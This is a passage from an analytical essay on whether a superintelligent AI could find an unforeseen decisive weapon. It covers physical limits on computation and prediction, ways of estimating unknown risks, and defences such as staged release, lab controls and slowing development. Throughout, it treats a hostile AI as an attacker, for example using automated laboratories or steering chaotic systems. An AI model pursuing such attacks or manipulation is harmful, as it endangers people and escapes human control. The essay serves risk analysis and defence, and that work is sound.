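Charles Babbage is a more extreme case. He had worked out the principles of an automatic computer in the nineteenth century, but Clarke says that nobody could then make the parts precisely enough. (Engineers in London later built one of his simpler machines to the standards of his own day, and it works, so a lack of money and patience may have been just as important.)

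The argument for speed is stronger if we also count the time before the discovery, which lead time leaves out. Physicists had experimental evidence of fission for more than four years before anyone understood it. Something similar happened with Hughes's radio signals and with the DNA repeats that led to CRISPR. An AI that read and remembered everything might find other discoveries in data that has already been published.

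Better thinking can also reduce how much has to be built. The Manhattan Project used several methods of separating uranium, partly because nobody knew which would work. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists $512 million for one plant and $478 million for another that used a different method. Someone who had known from the start how to make one method work well might have needed only one plant.

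How much all this matters depends on the share of the work that an AI can't speed up. If a share *s* of a project is thought, and an AI does that part *a* times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*a*).

However large *a* becomes, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − *s*). *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) suggested that thinking might account for 90 per cent of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, so AI could make it about ten times as fast. That estimate now looks too low for at least one part of mathematics. By djbinder's count, famous problems were solved in 2026 at more than sixty times the average rate of the previous three decades.

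Laboratory science has more steps that take time. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, estimated from published results that future AI might speed up thinking in biomedicine by up to 100 times and physical work by up to 25 times. In one example, an automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as people could. If a project's time were split evenly between thinking and physical work, these maximum figures would make it 40 times as fast. But if a tenth of the original time were spent waiting for something that nobody could speed up, such as cell growth, the project would be only about eight times as fast.

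Hebenstreit and colleagues interviewed eight senior researchers, who doubted that AI could greatly speed up the design and running of experiments. The study deliberately excluded the possibility that AI would replace experiments with simulations or find entirely new ways of doing research. Its figures are therefore a better guide to faster versions of today's laboratories than to what a superintelligence might do.

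In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) assumes that AI does nearly all computer-based scientific work better and more cheaply than people, and asks what would still limit science. One limit he identifies is access to the physical world. Agents can choose better experiments and use simulations to rule out bad ideas, but they cannot obtain new measurements by reasoning alone. He describes a system that connected scientific ideas over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred, its new concepts stopped moving further from its starting point. A better system might keep progressing for longer before it needed new data.

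The appendix to *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) adds that running many experiments at once has limited benefit, because scientists often need one result before they can plan the next test. It also cites an estimate of about 10<sup>33</sup> possible drug-like molecules. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 30 million billion years. But chemists choose which molecules to test, and the argument for fast progress is that a better theory would leave far fewer to try. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, though sceptical, mentions a similar reply, that a superintelligence might need fewer measurements.

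Automation may remove some of the obstacles. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes laboratories that AI systems could use much as programmers use an online service. It predicts that research will speed up at different rates in different fields, depending on how easily researchers can check results. A hostile AI could also use such laboratories if their owners gave it access.

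Much of this debate is about medicine, which can be a misleading guide to weapons. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has speculated that AI could cut clinical trials to about a year by designing better drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier to progress. But an attacker doesn't have to recruit patients, satisfy an ethics board or show that a product is safe, and so would avoid some of the longest delays in medicine.

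Other delays would be worse for an attacker. Researchers can test a drug openly and try again if it fails, but someone preparing a surprise attack has to test in secret, and a failed first attempt may alert the defenders. This matters more for attacks that depend heavily on untested physical equipment, and least for code-breaking, which an AI could test privately on a computer.

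## Whether physical limits give a margin of safety

A superintelligence would have to obey the laws of physics, but a physical limit protects people from an attack only if the limit is real and the attack would have to exceed it. People have called very different things physical limits, and some are much more likely than others to still hold after a new discovery.

### Five kinds of limit

The most reliable limits are conservation laws, such as conservation of energy, and the rule that no signal travels faster than light. Physicists have tested them thoroughly, and they have held up even when new discoveries seemed to break them. Radium, for example, seemed to produce heat from nothing until physicists found that the energy came from inside the atom. But the radium case is also a reason for caution, because we can't use a conservation law to work out which stores of energy exist. A chemist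 in 1890 who calculated the largest explosion a kilogram of material could produce would have applied a correct law and been wrong by a factor of millions, because nobody then knew about the energy inside atoms.

Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, so no AI can send a message along the surface from Spain to New Zealand any faster. A signal that went straight through the planet, as particles called neutrinos can, would take about 43 milliseconds, so even this limit depends on which routes the calculation covers. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, note that light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of the H100, a widely used AI chip. The chip completes about 120 million cycles in 67 milliseconds, so an AI spread over several continents would have to work as separate parts that exchange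 messages. But people take longer than 67 milliseconds to react to a loud noise, so the delay would not help them much.

Thermodynamic limits, such as Carnot's limit on heat engines, are almost as reliable. Carnot's limit still held after physicists abandoned the theory of heat he had in mind. But people can apply such limits too widely. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation in a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat. Rolf Landauer later showed that the minimum applies only to operations that lose information, as Lloyd recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*.

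Other limits assume that we have listed every relevant process. We can trust them more when the margin is large enough to cover a process we missed, as it was for igniting the atmosphere. They deserve less trust when nobody has looked hard for missing processes, as with the horizon argument against transatlantic radio.

Some limits are conjectures. If many capable people have tried and failed to beat one, that is evidence that it is real, but experts also believed in the *n* log *n* limit on multiplication until an AI beat it this October. In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, the blogger reggieraye points out that if P ≠ NP, that holds for every possible reasoner. But nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, and a proof would not stop anyone from finding answers that are good enough. For example, a delivery company can deliver its parcels without finding the shortest possible route.

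The limits of present engineering are the least likely to last. They matter in the short term, because even a brilliant attacker can't use a factory that nobody has built, but engineers keep overcoming them. Lloyd calls Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and many engineering limits likewise reflect what people have worked out so far rather than what physics allows.

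### Landauer's limit and a current chip

An erased bit always ends up as 0, whether it started as 0 or 1. The information about how it started has to go somewhere, and if it goes into the random motion of nearby molecules, it warms them. At temperature *T*, erasing one bit therefore releases at least

*kT* ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules.

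According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its current Rubin AI chips can do 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> calculations per second on 16-bit numbers. Each calculation therefore uses about 6 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules, or 220 million times Landauer's limit for one bit.

That comparison makes the chip look worse than it is, because a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, involves many bits. In *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, Tkachenko (2025) assumes that a digital chip erases 16 bits per calculation. Ho and colleagues estimate that even a very efficient chip would have to switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for a 4-bit calculation. With long multiplication, a 16-bit calculation would have to switch 16 times as many, or 480 to 48,000. The table shows how the result changes if switching a transistor erases one bit.

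| Bits erased per 16-bit calculation | Minimum energy (joules) | Rubin uses more by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> | 220 million |
| 16 | 4.6 × 10<sup>−20</sup> | 14 million |
| 480 | 1.4 × 10<sup>−18</sup> | 450,000 |
| 48,000 | 1.4 × 10<sup>−16</sup> | 4,500 |

Today's kind of chip can't reach Landauer's limit. Ho and colleagues estimate that a transistor needs roughly 10 to 350 times that much energy to switch reliably, and sending signals along wires takes energy too. Their central estimate is that such chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100.

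Other kinds of computer might use less energy. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation in reversible steps, which lose no information and so don't have to release this heat. Tkachenko calculates that an idealised analogue network could run on about 100,000 times less energy than Landauer's limit implies for a digital version. He argues that the limit applies to a certain kind of memory, not to computation as such. But real devices need extra energy for many other reasons, including speed. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) notes that any computer that finishes in a finite time must use more than the ideal minimum.

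For a threat model, the energy needed for the thinking behind an attack matters more. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the brains of the couple of thousand people who worked at Los Alamos used about 40 kilowatts in total. An AI running at a 100-megawatt site would have 2,500 times as much power, so it could be far less efficient than a brain and still have enough to design a terrible weapon.

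### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

The physicist Seth Lloyd asked how fast a one-kilogram computer could run if only the laws of physics held it back. In quantum mechanics, a system with little energy can't change quickly from one clearly distinct state to another, and a computer has to make such a change whenever it flips a bit. With energy *E*, it can perform at most

2*E*/(π*ħ*)

operations per second, where *ħ* is about 1.05 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds. Lloyd let the computer use all the energy in its mass, *mc*², which for a kilogram is 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules. The result is 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second.

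A Rubin chip does 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit calculations per second. Even if we count each one as 48,000 operations, the chip is about 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> times slower than Lloyd's laptop. Lloyd says ordinary computers fall so far short because nearly all their energy is locked up in the mass of their particles and because they use billions of electrons to store a single bit. To reach the limit, an engineer would have to release all the energy in the laptop's mass and control it during the calculation.

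This ceiling is too high to matter in a threat model. An AI chip could be a trillion trillion times as fast as today's and still be well below it. The ceiling may also be less firm than it looks. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, argues that energy alone doesn't limit a computer's speed. Deriving a limit also requires assumptions about how densely the computer can store information and how fast that information can travel.

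### When a limit protects people

We can measure a physical limit's margin of safety by dividing what the harm requires by the most that the limit allows. For the radio death ray of 1935, this ratio was about 3,000. If the ratio is below one, the limit does not prevent the harm.

Any harm that has already happened is physically possible. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people. A flu virus is about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across and carries almost no energy, but it can spread around the world because it uses the energy and materials of the people it infects. Countries also have about 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. So we can't use physics alone to show that no attacker could do enormous harm. These examples don't prove that an attacker could cause human extinction, but nobody has found a physical limit that would rule it out.

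Physical limits are more useful for ruling out particular plans. Defenders can ignore a plan that needs messages to travel faster than light or a bomb to ignite the atmosphere.

Physical limits can also set minimum times. For example, a gene drive can't spread faster than the animals breed. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers AIs that build better AIs, which in turn build better ones. He shows that their abilities can't grow without limit in a finite time unless the time needed to build each generation shrinks towards zero. If each generation took at least a month, there could be only 12 in a year, however much each one improved on the last. But that minimum would come from engineering rather than physics, so the AIs might shorten it, and even 12 large improvements could be dangerous.

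Energy use can help defenders find a hidden threat. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. If a 100-megawatt site cooled itself only by evaporating water, it would need more than 3,000 tonnes a day. Inspectors could look for the power lines, the water supply and the warm buildings. But conservation of energy doesn't fix how much energy a task takes. If chips became 200 times as efficient, the same calculations would need only half a megawatt, which is much easier to hide. Freitas's heat limit on nanomachines had the same weakness.

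### Limits on prediction

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a mind that could calculate the entire future from the position of every object and the forces acting on each one. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that no real mind could do this, because many systems are chaotic. Measurements are never perfect, and in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially.

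Heninger (2023) uses pinball as an example. Each time the ball hits one of the round bumpers, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. If the uncertainty starts at *δ* and a prediction becomes useless once it reaches *L*, the number of bounces anyone can predict is

*n* = log<sub>5</sub>(*L*/*δ*).

Suppose the bumpers are 2.4 centimetres across and we know the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre. We can then predict three bounces. If we measure a million times more precisely, to about the width of an atom, we can predict only about 12.

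It can be hard to tell where a physical limit lies. Meteorologists have long believed that nobody can forecast the weather in detail more than about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 study in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. They took GraphCast, an AI weather model, and repeatedly adjusted its starting data until its forecasts matched the actual weather in 2020. This reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and the forecasts remained somewhat useful for more than 30 days.

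The researchers had to know the outcome to find the right adjustments, so this method can't predict next month's weather. Some of the adjustments probably made up for GraphCast's faults. When the researchers put the same starting data into a different model, the error fell by at most 21 per cent. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they changed GraphCast itself instead of the starting data and got a similar improvement. The two-week limit is therefore less certain than people thought, but nobody has shown how to beat it in a real forecast.

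AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the argument to a story people sometimes tell about superintelligence. The AI says something that slightly changes its operator's tone of voice with the next person he meets, starting a long chain of events that ends with factories making weapons. No intelligence could plan this, because the chain would pass through too many unpredictable things, including human brains. AI Impacts thinks that where a brain behaves chaotically, even the best possible simulation would stop matching it within about a second, which would make people harder to manipulate.

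But an agent can often get what it wants without predicting much. A pinball player doesn't need to know where the ball will be after 12 bounces, because she can wait for it to come back and then hit it. AI Impacts accepts that a machine could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the table. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* adds that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable things.

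An agent may also be able to make a chaotic system more predictable. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, two rods joined end to end. It normally swings chaotically, but a fast vibration can hold it upright. The post also objects that the argument from chaos would imply that people can't carry out plans, yet they do so in the same chaotic world.

Chaos is therefore a good reason to worry less about long and delicate plots, but it gives little protection against an attack that works however the details turn out. Someone who releases a contagious germ, for example, doesn't need to know who will infect whom. Steering a chaotic system also takes constant attention. AI Impacts notes that anyone trying to control the weather would have to adjust their methods every day. If an AI has to keep watching and correcting its plan, defenders have more chances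 to notice it and cut it off.

### The Fermi paradox

In 1950 Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues why nobody had seen any sign of aliens. The galaxy has so many stars that some civilisations should be much older than ours. If advanced agents could do almost anything, at least one might have spread across the galaxy by now. Some people conclude that even the most advanced agents may face strict limits on what they can do.

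AI makes the puzzle harder in one way, because automated factories could make interstellar probes cheap. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) lists four possible explanations for why we haven't seen any: no old civilisation arose close enough to reach us, civilisations spread more thinly than we expect, their probes are here but we can't detect them, or something always stops civilisations from sending them. The paper favours the first. If that is correct, we can't infer what such a civilisation could do from the fact that we haven't seen its probes.

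Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) show in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that an empty galaxy need not be surprising. In a simple example, intelligent life depends on nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If every factor takes its average value, 0.1, the chance of intelligent life at any one star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is practically zero. But if we allow for uncertainty about each factor, the chance of an empty galaxy is about 21 per cent, because several factors may be very small together. When they combined scientists' published estimates, they found a roughly 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

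The possibility that we are alone makes seeing no sign of others weaker evidence that advanced agents can't spread across a galaxy. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that they can or can't. Suppose also that, if others exist, we would see no sign of them 10 per cent of the time if they can spread and 90 per cent if they can't. If we were sure that others existed, seeing no sign of them would lower the chance that they can spread from 50 to 10 per cent. If we initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that we are alone, it would fall only to about 37 per cent.

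Even this evidence is about travel between stars. A weapon could kill everyone on a planet without producing anything astronomers on another planet would notice, so an apparently empty sky is very weak evidence that no such weapon is possible.

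## Giving undiscovered threats a weight and acting on it

Physics doesn't rule out a decisive weapon that nobody has thought of, so defenders have to decide how much effort to devote to the possibility. Some people try to estimate the probability of such a weapon by counting past surprises, asking experts or modelling how often surprises occur. Others think a single probability is misleading and look for ways to decide without one.

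### Good–Turing estimation

While breaking German codes in the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to estimate the chance that the next thing they saw would be of a new kind. Good published the method in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded *N* birds, and *n*<sub>1</sub> of them belong to species she has seen exactly once. The chance that her next bird is a new species is about

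*n*<sub>1</sub>/*N*.

If 10 of the 200 birds in her notebook are the only ones of their species there, the chance that the next bird she sees will be a new species is about 5 per cent. Any of the 200 could have been the last one she saw, and it would have been new to her then only if its species appears nowhere else in the notebook. That is true of 10 birds in 200.

An insurer with records of 200 cyberattacks could use the same formula, but the answer would depend on how it sorted them. If it sorts them by the exact software flaw, perhaps 120 are one of a kind, so the formula gives a 60 per cent chance that the next attack will use a new flaw. If it sorts them by general method, such as stolen passwords or fake emails, perhaps only four are one of a kind, and the chance of a new method is 2 per cent. Neither figure measures how much damage a new kind of attack would do.

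The formula also assumes that the future resembles the past. A birdwatcher who flies to another continent should expect far more than 5 per cent of the birds to be new. A hostile superintelligence would make the formula even less reliable, because it might deliberately choose a method its victims had never seen.

### Expert judgement

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known estimate, a 1 in 30 chance that an unforeseen human-made risk will cause an existential catastrophe within a century. He defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. He also put the chance at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 10 for AI that doesn't share human values, and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, so the true chance for unforeseen risks could be anywhere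 from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10.

Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI already includes the chance that a hostile AI kills everyone with a method nobody had foreseen. His 1 in 30 is therefore not an estimate of the danger from unknown AI weapons.

Such judgements are hard to check because there is no record of similar catastrophes to compare them with. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI strategy, describes a tournament in which specialists and successful forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about existential risks. The specialists gave much higher estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, and neither group changed its estimates much. Someone estimating the chance of an unforeseen danger has even less evidence to use, because they cannot describe the danger as the tournament's participants could.

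### A model of how often surprises arrive

If unforeseen dangers come from research, the risk should depend on how much research people and AIs do rather than on how many years pass. Suppose researchers make one major surprising discovery per 30 years of research at the normal pace, and AI then does 50 years' worth in five. That is the pace that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers more likely than not. We would expect 50/30, or about 1.7, major surprises. If they arrive independently, the chance of at least one is

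1 − *e*<sup>−50/30</sup> ≈ 81 per cent.

If one surprise in 20 gives whoever has it a decisive weapon, the chance of at least one of those is

1 − *e*<sup>−50/(30 × 20)</sup> ≈ 8 per cent.

Five years of research at the normal pace would give about 0.8 per cent. All of these inputs are illustrative, and the table shows how the result changes when we vary one at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of a major surprise | Chance of a decisive one |
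|---|---|---|
| As above | 81% | 8% |
| One surprise per 10 years of research | 99% | 22% |
| One surprise per 100 years of research | 39% | 2.5% |
| AI does 10 years' worth in five | 28% | 1.7% |
| AI does 100 years' worth in five | 96% | 15% |
| 1 surprise in 5 is decisive | 81% | 28% |
| 1 surprise in 100 is decisive | 81% | 1.7% |

The chance of a decisive surprise ranges from 0.1 per cent, if we choose the most reassuring value for all three inputs, to 86 per cent, if we choose the most worrying.

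The share of surprises that are decisive is the hardest input to estimate. Suppose we count ten major surprises in the past, none of them decisive. If the true share were 1 in 4, we would still see ten non-decisive surprises in a row about 6 per cent of the time, so ten cases can't rule out a share that high. The record is also biased, because if a surprise had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it.

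The model also assumes that surprises keep coming at the same rate per year of research. They may come faster in mathematics, where AI can work without a laboratory, or become rarer as scientists use up the easy discoveries. The 8 per cent figure is only the chance that someone finds a decisive method. A catastrophe would also require a hostile AI or person to get hold of the method and use it before anyone stopped them. If the chance of that were 1 in 10, the risk would be about 0.8 per cent.

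The model is therefore more useful for comparing situations than for estimating the risk. Whatever the true rate is, ten times as much research in the same five years means about ten times the risk, as long as the risk is small and nothing else changes.

### Deciding without a single number

In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson examine how to reason about possibilities we haven't thought of. One proposed rule is that when we think of a new possibility, we should take its probability from the catch-all and keep the ratios between the old possibilities' probabilities the same. Steele and Stefánsson argue that this rule doesn't hold in general. A mechanic who first learns that cars have anti-theft devices could follow it without changing his view of whether the battery or the starter motor is more likely to be at fault. But if he learns instead that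 mice chew through wires, and that the starter motor's wires are the easiest to reach, he should now think a starter problem more likely relative to a battery problem.

They also point out that people can learn when they are likely to have missed something, even if they can't tell what. A mechanic who has only worked on petrol cars should expect more surprises from an electric one. The synthetic biologists who met in 2019 and liked the idea of mirror bacteria could have noticed that no immunologist was present.

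Defenders can also use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $1,000 billion disaster. On average, it is worth the money if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2 per cent. Defenders who think the chance is between 1 and 20 per cent can approve the programme without agreeing on a figure. If it cost $20 billion, the chance would have to be above 4 per cent, which falls inside their range, so they couldn't decide from the range alone. Choosing the ends of the range can also be as arbitrary as choosing a single number.

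Hansson, who proposed the two tests for mere possibility arguments, also recommends hypothetical retrospection. Before making a decision, we imagine looking back on it from several possible futures and ask whether we could defend it in each, given what we knew when we made it. Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a powerful model to everyone at once. If it does, and somebody uses the model to find a terrible weapon, the company has to explain why it didn't start with a small group. If it starts with a small group and nothing goes wrong, it has to explain to patients why a useful tool reached them three months late. The second explanation is much easier to give. If the delay were 20 years, the company might struggle to defend itself in either future, and the method doesn't specify how much weight to give each failure.

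To decide which mere possibilities to take most seriously, Hansson suggests asking whether the danger is new, whether its effects could spread without limit in space or time, and whether it disturbs a complex system such as an ecosystem. An unknown weapon controlled by a superintelligence could meet all three criteria, but so could some unknown benefits.

### Writing scenarios and then pricing them

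In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. In their method, one group writes a detailed story about a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much damage it would do. An agency then adds the results to its estimate of the total risk, publishes them and asks for another story.

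The United States government already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material in the centre of Atlanta, and it specified the street corner, the hour and the direction of the wind.

If a catastrophe happens *λ* times a year on average and costs *ξ* each time, the expected loss is *λξ* a year. An analyst who doesn't study scenarios, and who notices imaginable risks of this kind with probability *π*, will on average underestimate the loss by

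(1 − *π*)*λξ*.

For example, a disaster that costs $100 billion and happens once in 200 years has an expected cost of $500 million a year. An analyst who notices one in five such risks will miss an average of $400 million a year per risk.

This result depends on the underwriters' estimates being right on average, which nobody can check until some of the disasters happen. Carpenter and colleagues consider what would happen if a story frightened underwriters too much. They expect that keeping the writers and the underwriters apart will help, because an underwriter who didn't write the story has less reason to believe it.

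The method can help people imagine catastrophes they hadn't thought of, but it gives no estimate of those that remain unimagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who speculate a lot may become overconfident and underestimate what they still haven't imagined.

Comparing lists from separate teams could give a rough estimate of how many scenarios have been missed. Suppose two teams each write 20 scenarios, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found half of what the second team found, so it may have found about half of everything such teams could imagine. That would make about 40 scenarios in total. The two lists contain 30 different scenarios, so about 10 would be missing. If both teams had read the same reports, their lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low. The method also can't count scenarios that neither team could have imagined.

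### What developers and regulators do

OpenAI published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) said the following May that it was still the foundation of the company's approach. Dangers that don't meet the framework's five criteria for close tracking can go into "research categories", such as nuclear weapons and AI systems that copy themselves and gather resources. OpenAI tries to develop better threat models and tests for these categories. This lets the company work on threats it doesn't yet understand well, but only once someone has thought of them. OpenAI also says that Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria, so the two companies may well overlook the same threats.

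The framework reserves its "critical" level for new kinds of threat with "no ready precedent", and it describes new hacking methods as generally the most serious because they are unpredictable. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company concluded in September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach this level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could test for this ability without knowing in advance which flaws the model would find.

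*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework's sections on safeguards mostly don't say how sure the company has to be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This omission matters even more for unknown threats, because nobody can test a safeguard against an undiscovered method.

The European Commission's code of practice sets out a broader search. Besides the four risks it specifies, developers have to list others under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then decide which of these count as systemic, considering features such as how fast each harm could spread and whether it is reversible. For every systemic risk, they write scenarios and run tests, including open-ended ones that might reveal unexpected behaviour. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has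 written a sample framework for companies that follow the code, with sections on exploratory tests and open-ended attempts to find problems.

Developers must also include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for the possibility that models may improve after the assessment and that similar assessments may have been wrong in the past. The formula for flawed arguments is based on the same idea, but the code specifies only that the margin should be "appropriate", so a developer could choose a very small one.

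The code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the law. CSET expects the code to improve safety if enough developers adopt it. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information and recall models were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter complained that it was "nobody's job" at the EU's AI Office to watch the frontier of AI development and consider what it meant for the office's work. They recommended a foresight unit, regular reviews of the code and, in rare cases, emergency updates.

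### Measures that don't depend on a known method

Many defences work only against known methods of attack. A laboratory supplier can check DNA orders against a list of dangerous viruses, a company can train its model to refuse questions about nerve gas, and a programmer can fix a known flaw. These defences are often cheap and affect few innocent people. Defences that work against a wider range of methods usually cost more.

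A developer can release a new model in stages, starting with a small group of vetted users and adding more as it learns how they use it. The first group can include defenders, giving them time to find and repair weaknesses. But a small group may not reveal a rare danger. If one user in 100,000 would discover a catastrophic use, a first group of 1,000 has only a 1 per cent chance of including such a person. Staged release also doesn't protect against a model that is dangerous inside the company. Its main drawbacks are that other users have to wait and that the developer decides who gets the advantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping advanced AI available to many parties, because otherwise a few people could gain too much power.

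**Limits on laboratories and materials.** An unknown weapon may still need familiar equipment. Suppliers can check the identity of every customer, whatever the order, and automated laboratories can require a person to approve unusual experiments. OpenAI notes in its governance framework that anyone who wants a nuclear weapon faces physical barriers, including the need for fissile material and specialised equipment. Controls on such things would hinder many designs at once. But a discovery can make a controlled material, piece of equipment or step unnecessary, as CRISPR removed the need to design a new protein for each target, and code-breaking needs no laboratory. The controls also delay honest scientists. Ting Zhu objected that a broad halt on mirror biology would hold back useful drugs, and the same objection applies to any rule that covers much more than the dangerous work.

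**Detecting unusual germs.** Most medical tests look for a particular germ, but laboratories can also read all the genetic material in sewage samples and look for any sequence that is quickly becoming more common. If an infection doubles every three days, noticing it when one person in 100,000 has it, rather than one in 1,000, gives health officials about 20 more days. This method still assumes that the germ has ordinary genetic material. Standard sequencing would miss a mirror bacterium because the enzymes it uses can't read mirror DNA. Routine monitoring also costs money every year, produces false alarms and can raise worries about privacy. As McCluskey said of nanomachines, noticing a disaster early doesn't mean anyone can stop it. Clean indoor air would help against many airborne germs even if nobody had identified them, but improving the ventilation in millions of buildings would be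 expensive.

Slowing development is the measure that assumes the least about how an attack would work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a recent example. After a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened security and monitoring. In mid-August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. The company says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays", and estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running it.

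In the model of surprises, halving the pace of research reduces the chance of a decisive discovery within five years from 8 to about 4 per cent. But if researchers eventually do the same 50 years' worth of work, the total chance is still 8 per cent. A slowdown therefore helps in the long run only if people use the time to prepare.

Time to think can matter a great deal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that if history had run ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who helped negotiate its end, wrote that if he and his colleagues had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a course "filled with far more risks".

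Critics of slowing down point out that it also delays cures and new defences, and that if a careful company slows down alone, a less careful one may overtake it. An agreement between all the leading developers would avoid the second problem, but governments would need a way to check that the developers were keeping to it.
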